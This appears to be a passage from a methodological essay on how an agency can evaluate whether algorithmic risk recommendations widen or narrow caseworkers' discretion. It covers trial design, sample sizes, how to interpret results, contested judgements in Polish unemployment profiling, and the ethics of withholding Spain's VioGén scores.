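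The agency should also record how long it takes to follow the advice and to depart from it, and how often supervisors question each choice. Without these records, it cannot tell whether discretion has widened or narrowed.

Next, at least two experienced reviewers read a sample of the files and the screeners' reasons, with any mention of the recommendation removed so that they do not know what the software advised or whether the screener saw it. They should also not know what later happened to the child, because a decision can look careless once the reader knows it ended badly. The reviewers note the facts and options the screener considered and say which action they would support. The agency can then compare their answers with the stored recommendations to estimate which advice was wrong.

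Finally, the agency follows the children in both groups, whether or not anyone investigated their families. If it followed only the investigated families, it would face the selective-labels problem. Hospital records are useful because they do not depend on the agency's own decisions.

### How many cases an agency needs

An agency needs enough cases to distinguish a real effect from chance. Suppose screeners investigate 50% of the families for whom the software would recommend it when they see only the score, and the agency wants to detect an increase to 55%. The usual calculation allows a 5% risk of a false alarm and requires 80% power. With p₁ and p₂ for the two rates, the number of cases in each group is:

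- n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

For an increase from 50% to 55%, this gives about 1,560 cases per group, or 3,120 in all. Only families with a score of 12 or more count towards that total. An agency that only wanted to detect an increase to 60% would need about 385 per group.

The formula is valid only if decisions are independent, but decisions by the same screener tend to be alike. If the agency assigns whole screeners to one version of the software, it has to multiply the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of cases per screener and ρ measures how similar one screener's decisions are, from 0 to 1. With 40 cases per screener and a ρ of 0.05, the multiplier is 2.95. Each group then needs about 4,600 cases, or 115 screeners, which is more than many agencies employ. Assigning families instead reduces this problem, because each screener uses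 both versions and the agency can compare her decisions under each.

The Dane County results give some idea of the precision to expect. With 1,891 people, Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated the 5.6-point increase in agreement with a standard error of 2.0, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 2 to 10 points.

The subset with first judgements can't be too small either. In Office A, staff disagreed with 6% of the advice, so 200 cases would contain only about 12 disagreements. A sample of 1,000 would contain about 60, and the estimate that staff kept their own view in 83% of disagreements would still be uncertain by about 10 percentage points in either direction. Measuring effects on children may require far larger samples, because serious harm is rare.

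### What different results indicate

The five measures can give conflicting results, so the agency should interpret them together with the outcomes and the burden of departing from the advice.

| Result | What it probably indicates |
|---|---|
| Choices barely change and staff keep most disagreements | The recommendation has little influence, perhaps because staff ignore it |
| Choices move towards the advice, staff cite less evidence, and they reject right and wrong advice equally often | Staff defer to the software, and their discretion has narrowed |
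| Choices move towards the advice, but staff cite more evidence and mostly reject wrong advice | Staff learn from the advice, and their discretion has widened if departing from it is no harder |
| Each person considers more options, but the office as a whole considers fewer | Individual discretion may have widened while variety across the agency has fallen |
| Departing from the advice takes longer, but outcomes improve | Discretion has narrowed and decisions have improved |
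| Staff consider more evidence and options at no extra cost, but outcomes stay the same | Discretion has widened without a clear improvement in decisions |
| The spread of decisions falls and mistakes increase | Staff increasingly make the same errors as the software |
| Staff override often, but reject right and wrong advice equally often | Staff use their discretion without correcting the software |

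An agency should not read "no significant change" as "no change". If the estimated effect is 1 point and the confidence interval runs from −6 to 8, the recommendation could still substantially influence decisions. The first row applies only if the interval is narrow enough to rule out an effect that would matter.

Changes in how much evidence people require are also easy to miss, so Benk and Miller argue that measuring accuracy and reliance is not enough. The agency should therefore report needless investigations and missed cases separately.

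### When the question changes the answer

A screener who has to enter a first judgement may read the file more carefully than usual, or be reluctant to change her answer afterwards. Either way, the agency would measure how she behaves when asked for a first judgement, which she does not normally have to give.

The agency can estimate this effect by using the groups without the question. Suppose it asks staff for their first judgements in 1,000 cases, and they disagree with the recommendation in 300 and keep their own view in 80 of those, or 27%. In another 1,000 cases without the question, staff override the recommendation 50 times. If they would have disagreed in 300 of these cases too, they kept their view in about 17% of disagreements. This estimate assumes that the question affects only whether staff stick to their first judgement, not what that judgement is.

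Staff may also hide their real opinions if managers can see them. A screener who expects her supervisor to compare her first judgements with the software's advice has a reason to enter what she thinks the software will recommend. The agency could share the first judgements only with the evaluators and promise not to use them in staff appraisals.

### When people disagree about what is wrong

Measuring the override gap requires knowing which advice was wrong. This is easy to establish if the software used the wrong person's record, but much harder if the advice reflects a value judgement.

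The Polish scoring rules contained many such judgements. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that civil servants wrote most of the questionnaire and a statistician later revised it only slightly. Someone who said that the job centre should find them work received 7 points. Every woman received 1 point for being a woman. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska argue that the tool imposed an ideal of how an unemployed person should think and behave.

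The consequences were also ambiguous. People in the third profile had little access to training or subsidised jobs, but they kept their free health insurance without having to look for work. For a seriously ill man who mainly needed insurance, the third profile might have been the better result. A clerk who moved him to the second would have given him access to more help but exposed him to penalties if he failed to cooperate. Reviewers might disagree about whether that override was correct, depending on whether they care more about employment or his health.

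An agency can deal with this by separating factual errors from disputed judgements. For example, reviewers might consider 100 recommendations wrong, 40 because they contain a factual error and 60 because of how the reviewers weigh different aims. The agency should calculate the override gap for the 40 alone, then show how the result changes under different views of the other 60. It should not use the software's own target as the only standard, since that would count some good overrides as mistakes.

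### When withholding advice could cause harm

A recommendation could help screeners find children in danger or lead them to overlook some, so a trial that shows it to only half of the screeners could leave children unprotected in either group. A randomized trial is easiest to justify when the agency doesn't know which effect is more likely, and when every family still gets a decision from a trained official who can see the score.

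Green's demand for evidence before adoption favours testing a tool early. A trial before the full launch also takes less away from people, because nobody relies on the advice yet. An agency that cannot train all its offices at once could train them in random order and compare those that start early with those that start late. It should still ask an independent ethics committee to review the plan, tell the public about the trial, and agree in advance on what evidence of harm would end the trial.

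This design is too dangerous for some uses. In Spain, the VioGén score determines how the police protect a woman. At the lowest levels they check on her discreetly from time to time, and at the highest they give her an alarm button. Hiding a high score from an officer could lead to a woman's death. The police could always display the highest scores and randomise only cases near a boundary between two lower levels, but the results would then apply only to those cases.

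The police could also run the whole test on old files, with names removed, and give different officers different versions of the software. This would put nobody at risk and let them measure how much decisions vary at the same time. But, as in a laboratory, officers would face few consequences, so the test could miss much of the pressure they feel at work.
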